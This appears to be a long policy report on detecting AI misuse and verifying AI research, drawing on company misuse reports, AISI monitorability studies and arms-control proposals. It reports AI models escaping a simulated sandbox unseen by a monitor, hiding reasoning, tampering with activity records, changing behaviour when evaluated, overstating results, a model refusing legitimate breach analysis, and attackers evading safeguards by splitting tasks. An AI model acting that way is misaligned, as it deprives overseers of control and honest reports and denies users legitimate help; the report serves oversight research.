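| Tool calls (commands an agent sends to other programs) | What the agent did and what came back | What people did with the results |
| Code and documents | What the project can do so far | Parts that people made elsewhere |
| Account data, such as login addresses and dates | Which accounts may belong together | Who is really using them |

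Account data can mislead an overseer because accounts and customers do not always match one to one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an account that a reseller shared among more than a dozen unrelated customers. These customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Anthropic's model, Claude, within days. A monitor that assessed the account as a whole would have combined the work of strangers. In another case, nine accounts belonged to one small team, so a monitor that assessed each account separately would have missed the connection.

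A company also has no records of what people do with other companies' models. OpenAI noted in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that harmful activity is rarely limited to one platform, and that one Chinese propaganda operator used more than one AI model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where its developer can't see what they do with it.

A company has limited control over a system that was designed with its model but runs without it. A consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system monitors about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local machines with a local model. Anthropic closed the consultant's account, which ended the design work on Claude but did not affect the system.

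Some customers use services with "zero data retention", which store no conversations, so an investigator cannot reread the earlier steps. AI companies also cannot observe what happens in a laboratory. For example, one researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about bird flu experiments. Anthropic inferred from the labels on some genetic data that the research group probably had the actual viruses, but it could not confirm this.

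### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign to break into the computers of about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes.

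Each task the agent received looked legitimate by itself. The group relied mostly on freely available tools that honest security testers also use, so its choice of tools was a weak indicator too. The operators also lied about who they were, which worked at first.

The activity went on long enough to trigger detection. Investigators then took ten days to map the campaign, closing accounts and warning victims as they found them. By combining the records, they could see that the routine tasks were part of coordinated attacks on many organizations at once. The investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data.

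Ten days is very quick compared with the four years UN inspectors needed to get Iraq's first admission about biological weapons, but it covers only the time from the first alarm to a full understanding of the campaign. A handful of the break-ins succeeded, and outsiders cannot calculate how long the campaign went unnoticed because Anthropic gave no start date.

Claude also often overstated what it had achieved and sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. This slowed the attackers, who had to check its results. An overseer has the same problem, because an agent's account of its work may be wrong even when nobody has tried to falsify it.

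### Weapons software and suspicious purchases

Governments, UN panels and outside investigators have usually uncovered secret weapons work from recovered hardware and public sources. An AI company may see the work much earlier, while people are still writing the software. Anthropic's 2026 report includes six such cases: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

The group in Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and no single session revealed the full aim. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours returned to Claude to find out why. Anthropic discovered the project during an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and banned the accounts, but by then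 the group had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

In one of the Russian cases, a small freelance team was building software for a swarm of attack drones. This was the team with nine accounts, eight of which it had used only for ordinary freelance jobs. The drone work began in mid-May 2026, and the report covers activity that Anthropic stopped by the end of August, so the project lasted at most about three and a half months before the bans. By then, the team had loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards.

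The other Russian case closely resembles the problem export licensing offices face. A purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for magnetic sensors, solar-cell wafers and oxygen equipment for aircrews. Anthropic found the case particularly hard to identify because the price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches all seemed "individually mundane". The stated use of the sensors was civilian medical work.

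The manager had also used Claude to write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. Before 1991, the US Commerce Department had the orders for Iraq while intelligence agencies knew about the buyers. In this case one company, Anthropic, had both the orders and the buyer's explanation of them. Even so, it could not confirm whether some of the final customers belonged to the Russian government or arms industry. Its case would have been much weaker if the manager had written the briefings without Claude.

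A fraud can consist of exchanges that each look harmless. A Chinese company ran a network of dating apps in which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, while the company advertised the service as fully human. At least 25,000 real people talked to them within two weeks. Anthropic found that neither the deception nor how the company made money from it could be seen in any single exchange.

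Safeguards that judge requests separately do worse on harmful projects split into smaller tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying software, but the safeguards were less consistent when the work came as smaller tasks. Talos, a group at the security company Cisco, studied chat logs that hackers had accidentally left online. The logs also suggest that harmful projects can go unnoticed when a model receives them in parts, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

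### Following a lead beyond the model

Companies find some of these cases through outside information rather than by monitoring their own models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four sources of leads: detection tools, the company's enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information.

OpenAI's investigators also use evidence from outside their records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with AI-written social media posts and led to a supposed research institute in Israel. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of countries' "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The operators had tried to hide that they were Russian.

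In October OpenAI reported two more propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators ran a front organization in Latin America. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to produce the propaganda itself. The front organization's employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, so questioning them might have revealed little.

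In both this case and the Russian purchasing case, internal paperwork revealed more than the individual tasks. Someone reporting to a superior has to explain what the tasks are for, so a report makes it much easier to tell dangerous work from innocuous work than a price enquiry does. Plans and progress reports may be similarly useful for overseeing research agents, but only if people write them with the same company's model and describe the work honestly.

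### Biological research with two possible uses

In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier, a program that screens requests for dangerous content, blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could help vaccine development but could also make the virus more harmful. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, Anthropic's staff looked further because the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

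They found that the application was connected to a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. Anthropic banned the associated accounts the same month and informed governments and other affected AI companies. The operator regained access within days and later sent some biology requests to other companies' models, where Anthropic could not see them.

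Neither sign would have meant much alone. Scientists study dangerous viruses to develop vaccines, and military institutes also do ordinary medical research. Together the two signs justified an investigation, but they did not prove that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic says it does not claim that the researchers in its biology cases intended harm.

The classifier barely hindered two other projects, in which researchers used Claude to study and redesign natural toxins, largely for medical purposes. Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices from making known biological weapons, so new compounds were outside its scope, much as inverters were outside the export lists when Pakistan bought them. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins vague in official progress reports, which could be a sign of concealment or of ordinary caution about sensitive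 work.

Anthropic concludes that no classifier can prevent the harm from such research while allowing its benefits, because technical requests do not reliably show what a user intends. It banned both accounts for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service, so the bans do not show that it judged the research dangerous.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity that it associated with institutions of "adversarial" states. Even in this group, selected by employer, most of the roughly 35 separate research efforts it found were harmless, ordinary civilian science.

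### How far overseers can trust visible reasoning

Visible reasoning could help an overseer connect harmless-looking steps, because a model may write down what it thinks a step is for. In a few of the dating-app conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, although Claude continued to do its part of the work. A monitor reading only the replies would have missed this reasoning.

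The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is studying whether such evidence will remain available. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

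凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers measured the difficulty of mathematics problems a model could solve without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best model tested earlier. If a model can do that much unwritten work, an overseer who reads its written reasoning may find nothing about the step that matters.

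Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though this was still difficult when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were given explicit instructions, the tests show what they can do but not how often they do it in normal use.

In a third test, researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the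 escapes that required the most complicated actions.

The last result is encouraging for anyone overseeing long research projects, because building a new technology will often require a lot of reasoning. AISI thinks monitoring remains useful when unusual behaviour requires that much reasoning or is hard to hide. But it sees no sign that the overall trend will reverse by itself.

OpenAI expects the same trend. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at the company examined how well models can reason without writing it out and how well they can control what they write. Better initial training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while later training could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become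 more capable. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters much the same when the company released Astra. Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI says it did not intend this.

Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model is harder to monitor than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网科技. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with records of their activity and weaken monitoring of internal work. In those cases the agents' reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. Visible reasoning can so still expose an agent that interferes with its records, but innocent-looking reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

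Some models also change their behaviour when they think someone is watching. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once researchers told them about a monitor. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model will behave in ordinary use as it did in a test.

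Asking a model what it did is not a reliable alternative. In AISI's tests of hacking skills, models did not consistently admit to breaking the rules and described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's internal calculations may contain information that never appears in the text it produces, and researchers are developing tools to examine those calculations. Developers are starting to use simple tools in some of their products, but the more advanced ones are still experimental.

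These tools are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss of other evidence, such as visible reasoning. An overseer could still use their results as leads and look for tool calls or documents that confirm them. Even a perfect tool would reveal only what the model had worked out about a project. If a user gives an agent one small part and keeps the purpose secret, the agent may have no internal representation of the whole project for a tool to find.

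### Honest users whom the safeguards stop

In July 2026 staff at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, were responding to a break-in to its systems. They asked their usual AI model to analyse evidence of the attack, but it refused, which delayed their response, according to Cisco Talos. The Cisco group calls such delays a "safety penalty" and argues that attackers avoid it by using models without the same restrictions.

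Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in this argument. One incident also does not show how common such refusals are. But the problem is easy to understand, because evidence of a break-in is likely to contain the attacker's code and commands, so a request to analyse it can look like a request to attack someone. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to serve people who look for security flaws for a living.

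Biologists face similar restrictions. Anthropic has limited what its strongest models will do across a wide range of dual-use biology, partly because it can no longer be confident that they would not help a sophisticated user do dangerous research. Many of the people affected will be working on medicines and vaccines.

A company needs stronger evidence to refuse a request than to review a project, because an honest customer under review loses some privacy but can carry on working.

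Refusals can also reduce what a company sees. Cisco Talos advises security teams to consider having another model ready, possibly on their own machines, for work that their usual model refuses. This is sensible advice for a team in an emergency. But when honest users take their work elsewhere, the company no longer sees it and has fewer examples of legitimate work to compare with suspicious projects.

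### What companies choose to publish

The companies report only some of the cases they detect, and Anthropic describes the cases in its reports as the "most notable and novel" rather than typical. Like the inquiries into weapons programmes, the reports leave out every project that nobody noticed, so readers cannot work out a detection rate from them. Readers also cannot calculate a false-alarm rate without knowing how many investigations found nothing wrong.

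Investigators also find more misuse where they look for it. Anthropic's 30-day review covered institutions linked to particular states, and in many of its published cases the users were in countries where it does not offer Claude. Those users had already broken a rule, which gave the company a reason to investigate and simple grounds for a ban. A customer in a supported country who pays normally and works for a respectable laboratory would give it neither. The reports are therefore poor evidence of how often such customers do dangerous work.

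An absence of cases is equally hard to interpret. The only misuse in Anthropic's 2026 report that involved its strongest models concerned copying a model's abilities. The safeguards on those models may have driven other dangerous users away. The bird flu case supports this, because the classifiers limited that researcher to weaker models. But Anthropic may also have failed to detect some misuse of its strongest models.

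Companies also have an interest in how they present these cases, because a report of a foiled attack advertises both their vigilance and the power of their product. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and some of the biological agents in its biology cases, partly to protect scientists who may have done nothing wrong. This is a good reason, but without those details other specialists cannot check whether they would have judged the research the same way. Outside evaluators with access to a company's records could check some of these judgements.

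A more complete account could include an estimate of how many cases the monitors missed. To estimate this in its tests of hacking skills, AISI compared its automated monitor's results with examples of cheating that people had identified. It then published its totals as minimum figures. An AI company could similarly have people examine a random sample of the projects its monitors had passed, although dangerous projects are so rare that even a large sample might contain none.

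## Proposals for monitoring AI-run research

AI companies largely decide what to record, which projects to investigate and what to publish. Several researchers have considered how governments and other outsiders could check AI research more systematically, borrowing many of their methods from arms control. Most want to monitor research on AI itself, because a long series of ordinary improvements could add up to a dangerously capable system. They write less about customers who use AI to develop other dangerous technologies, although some of the methods would work for both.

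### Counting chips

Nuclear inspectors can start with uranium and plutonium, because every nuclear weapon needs one or the other. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computing power used to train leading models. The data centres that supply it use a lot of electricity, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes something close to a material balance for computing power. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any. Each data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, and inspectors would check it and calculate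 how much chip time it did not account for.

Suppose a hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, 300,000 are unaccounted for. A forbidden training run that needs 5 million chip-hours could not have taken place there that month. But 17 such data centres would together have enough unaccounted chip-hours for the run, so someone has to add up these hours across data centres.

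Inspectors could start counting chips now if governments let them in. Checking the registers is harder because it may involve repeating some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they survey need years of development, but physical access can often make up for missing technology.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is weaker on what a measurement can prove. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty could identify a banned missile type by measuring neutrons, and that any trained expert could check the result. No comparable measurement would reveal what harm an AI system will do. A count of chip-hours shows how much computation took place but not what it produced.

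Chip counts also miss a lot of early research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis by Barnett of the improved methods behind two 2024 models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres. Few individuals own that much computing power, but Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small.

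Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, and the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of the training. Researchers therefore need more chips to find out which ideas are worth using, and this makes them easier to notice. An overseer gets the clearest signs late, as with secret nuclear programmes.

### Where AI belongs among dual-use technologies

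Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to fall in their dead zone, where civilian and military uses look alike and both are widespread. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for AI in general and conclude that a treaty covering all of it would probably fail. They make an exception for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and so would stand out from most civilian work. Superintelligence also does not exist yet, so no army or economy depends on it. Inspections would therefore reveal little about a state's other activities, especially if the state kept the project's computers apart from those of its armed forces.

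If they are right, the development of superintelligence belongs in the easiest category, with long-range missiles after 1970. Daley is less optimistic about data centres. Their power supply, cooling and networks make them easy to observe, but one cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks one training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilize its computing power and where its bottlenecks are.

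The disagreement is partly about what to classify. Katzke and Futerman classify a project by its goal, while Daley classifies the equipment, which an overseer can observe. A satellite image of an enormous data centre does not show whether the owner plans to train a superintelligence or the next version of an office assistant. If a company reached superintelligence through a series of commercial products, there might never be a separate project to recognize. The exception is therefore most convincing for a government crash programme. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that the project would be harder to distinguish if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

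They argue that monitoring could be far from perfect and still be good enough, because the two sides face a "trust dilemma". Each prefers restraint if the other holds back, but would rather race than be the only one not racing. In their illustration, two states that hold back get 10 points each, and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A state should hold back too if:

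10p > 2p + 1(1 − p)

This is true whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%, so even weak evidence of a rival's restraint would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If the only state to race got 12 points instead of 2, racing would always be the better choice, even if a state were certain that its rival would hold back. Daley makes the same argument without numbers: a leader who expects a lasting advantage from winning has little reason to accept monitoring. Katzke and Futerman reply that a race offers no such advantage, because it would risk war, loss of control over the system, and an extreme concentration of power inside the winning country. The case for an agreement depends on which side is right, and monitoring technology cannot settle that.

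### Six layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes in detail how two states that distrust each other could check each other's large AI projects, covering uses of thousands of chips over several months. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared uses follow the rules and that there are no undeclared ones. Drawing on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts, the paper identifies six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own.

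| Layer | How it would work | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their own activity | Clearest view of what chips do | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a state may not trust |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
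| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use, for example, to check that the declared work adds up | Inspectors could add them to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems, and a probable need for separate trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Simple and nearly ready to use | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how well people lie |
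| National intelligence | Each state gathers its own information | May not need the other side's consent | Hard for third parties to check |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent, and the chance of missing a violation depends heavily on whether they are. If each layer had a 50% chance of detecting a violation and all six were independent, the chance that they would all miss it would be about 1.6%. But a small, loyal team could defeat whistleblower programmes and interviews at the same time, and one flaw in a chip's design might affect several of the technical layers. If the three technical layers always succeeded or failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the chance of a miss would rise to 25%.

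Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but many of the devices have not been built or tested. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could therefore come first. They also distinguish checking compliance with a rule from choosing a rule that prevents the danger.

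### Watching the research itself

Limits on chips would not stop progress that comes from better methods, so Scher asks how inspectors could enforce limits on AI research. The paper lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of the mechanisms help prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
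| Declared organizations likely to do restricted research | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, record-keeping |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Monitoring of model use, review of training methods |
| Spread of knowledge and systems | 3 | Protection of capable models, methods and data from theft |

Scher puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find a secret project. The precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for reporting financial wrongdoing, which offers informants 10% to 30% of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI programme could also offer asylum to informants and their families. Two senior insiders revealed far more about the Soviet biological weapons programme than outside observers had, which supports putting whistleblowers first.

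Whistleblowers can report a dangerous project only if they know what the work is for. When a manager divides the project into ordinary tasks, most of the staff may not know enough to report it. Research agents also reduce the number of potential whistleblowers, because fewer people are involved. Scher notes that a secret AI project now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the research.

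Resident auditors would work full-time inside the organizations most likely to break the rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike those inspectors, who compare familiar machinery with written standards, auditors in an AI laboratory would have to judge experiments that nobody had tried before.

Scher also proposes that an AI system screen a large laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents, because no auditor could read everything the laboratory produces. The system could report that a program contains a forbidden training method without showing inspectors the rest. Programmers already use automated tools to look for bugs and security flaws. It is harder to prove to inspectors that the review takes place every time and that nobody has tricked the reviewing system.

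The proposal that applies most directly to research agents is to monitor how models are used. Classifiers would check users' instructions, the agents' tool calls and the models' answers for restricted research. AI companies already run classifiers to detect other misuse, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to outsiders that the monitoring covers everything would be much harder. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a few unmonitored machines could be enough to do forbidden work.

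Under a registration scheme, organizations would submit their research plans before starting. Ethics boards already review studies on human subjects this way, and American regulators review clinical trials. Registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but it would also make deliberate ones harder to excuse, because anyone who did forbidden work would have had to avoid registering it. The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict what research will lead to. This is a serious problem when each step is harmless, because an honest researcher may register every experiment correctly without foreseeing what the combined results will make possible.

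Two less prominent proposals handle that problem better because they do not rely on predictions. In the first, inspectors review the methods used in large training runs and ask about any that are new and relevant to advanced AI. They would need a record of known methods instead of a description of the dangerous one. A secret group could still invent something on a few hidden chips, but it would risk discovery when it used the invention on a large monitored cluster. However, most new methods are probably harmless, so the check could cause many false alarms.

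The second proposal is to test finished models for improvements that nobody can explain. If an agreement limits both chips and research, a sudden gain in ability suggests that someone has broken one of the limits. This resembles a material balance but is much less exact, because researchers cannot predict well how a given amount of computing power and data will affect a model's abilities, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Scher would therefore treat a surprising result only as a reason to investigate.

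All these methods need a definition of restricted research, which Scher deliberately leaves open. The history of export controls suggests that this will be one of the hardest questions to settle. Scher cites the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2013 controls on intrusion software as a precedent, but they covered so much defensive work that the members had to revise them. Legal powers also achieve little if nobody uses them. Scher suggests modelling search warrants on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, but no member has ever done so.

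### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Coe and Vaynman showed that states may refuse inspections that reveal too much. Daley argues that in AI this problem can feed on itself:

1. A state fears espionage, so it limits what inspectors can see.
2. The inspectors are left with more doubt about whether the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks.
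4. Stricter checks reveal more, which increases the original fear.

AI can speed up this cycle by helping inspectors draw conclusions from small amounts of data. A series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected state also has to worry about what future systems will be able to extract from data inspectors store today.

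One of Daley's remedies is "filterability", which means that inspectors would collect only what they need to answer an agreed question, and the inspected side could check what they collected, kept and passed on. Baker and colleagues also rely on technology that protects confidential information. Daley points to recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but regards such methods as unproven against a hostile state. Daley's cycle is also an argument rather than a measured effect, and it may run slowly or stop if both governments badly want an agreement.

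Even with perfect filtering, governments would still have to make a political judgement about what counts as "adequate" verification, as in the test-ban talks of 1963. For a limit on training runs, they would have to decide the smallest hidden run that inspectors must be able to find, how likely inspectors must be to find it, and how soon.

Politicians can exploit uncertainty about how easily monitoring could be evaded. During the nuclear test-ban debates, opponents emphasized the assumptions that made an explosion easiest to hide, while supporters emphasized how difficult hiding one would be. Daley expects some objections to AI agreements to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". Experts from both sides could make this tactic harder by testing the monitoring methods together before negotiations begin. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them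 two decades, and AI is changing too quickly for that.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two AI companies have begun giving outsiders access without waiting for a treaty. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

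METR had already studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing data on models, computing power and staffing, along with employee surveys and about 15 interviews. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

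This example shows how outsiders can recognize a gradual build-up. No single improvement would have revealed the acceleration, so the team combined several kinds of evidence. They also tested whether faster growth in computing power accounts for the change, and are confident that it does not. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

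Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about the removals, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined in a letter of 4 December to provide the full report because the missing information could help other AI developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Governments have much the same difficulty verifying the IAEA's confidential evaluations.

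Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejected that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, published in September before Anthropic released its terms, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The October terms partly answer this objection by protecting METR's right to publish, but they do not give METR a regulator's legal powers.

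OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

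Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, so the evaluators cannot look around as freely as an employee could. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

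Timing is the main reason for evaluators to work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for risks that arise while the company is still developing it or using it internally. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but nuclear inspectors asked for reports on early research for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access and resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

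The assignments these groups have described concern the companies' own models and research. That work alone would not reveal a customer using a model to develop a dangerous technology.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis has an older form of private oversight that covers customers. Laboratories can order DNA made to their own designs, and many suppliers check both the order and the buyer before making the DNA.

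Screening began as a voluntary practice. Several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and its members promise to screen their orders. The US government published voluntary guidance for suppliers the following year. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not require this of private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order instructed officials to revise or replace the framework.

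The 2010 guidance recommended that suppliers keep records of orders for at least eight years. An investigator with a new suspicion could then check earlier purchases. A similar check is impossible with AI services that store no conversations. But neither the guidance nor the 2024 framework created a shared record of orders, so a supplier might know only what a customer had bought from it. Governments that sold equipment to Iraq in the 1980s had the same problem.

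### Privacy, repression and lost research

The people who propose these systems also warn of their risks. Scher writes that governments could misuse many of the mechanisms for political repression, excessive surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. For example, a government that can search everyone's conversations with AI models for forbidden research can also look for political dissent. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

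Scher suggests that automated reviewers do most of the reading, report only possible violations, and pass a case to a person only when necessary. This reduces how much inspectors see, but somebody still decides what the software looks for. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could turn the system against its opponents.

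They would also restrict monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips, which would protect the privacy of most companies, universities and private users. But researchers developed about half of the methods in Barnett's analysis on smaller projects, which this monitoring would miss. Catching that work early would require monitoring many more people, nearly all of them harmless.

Monitoring AI systems instead of people may ease the conflict. Scher notes that closely monitoring an AI system raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a researcher. This is a good argument for monitoring agents that a company runs in its own laboratory. It is weaker for agents that serve customers, because their records also contain the customers' plans, data and private questions.

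The system could hinder useful research even if nobody abused it. Registration causes delays, though Scher expects automated review to be much faster than today's ethics boards. A reviewer may still wrongly stop a harmless project, and some people may avoid permitted work because it seems too close to the limit.

Scher guesses that a strict government ban on frontier AI research would have a much larger effect, reducing the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. People who think superintelligence could end humanity will regard that as a success, while people who expect advanced AI to bring great benefits in medicine and education may regard it as a serious loss, even if both groups agree completely about how well the monitoring works.

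Some measures, such as whistleblower programmes, are worth having whichever view is right. These programmes require no new technology, and Scher considers them minimally invasive and hard to misuse.
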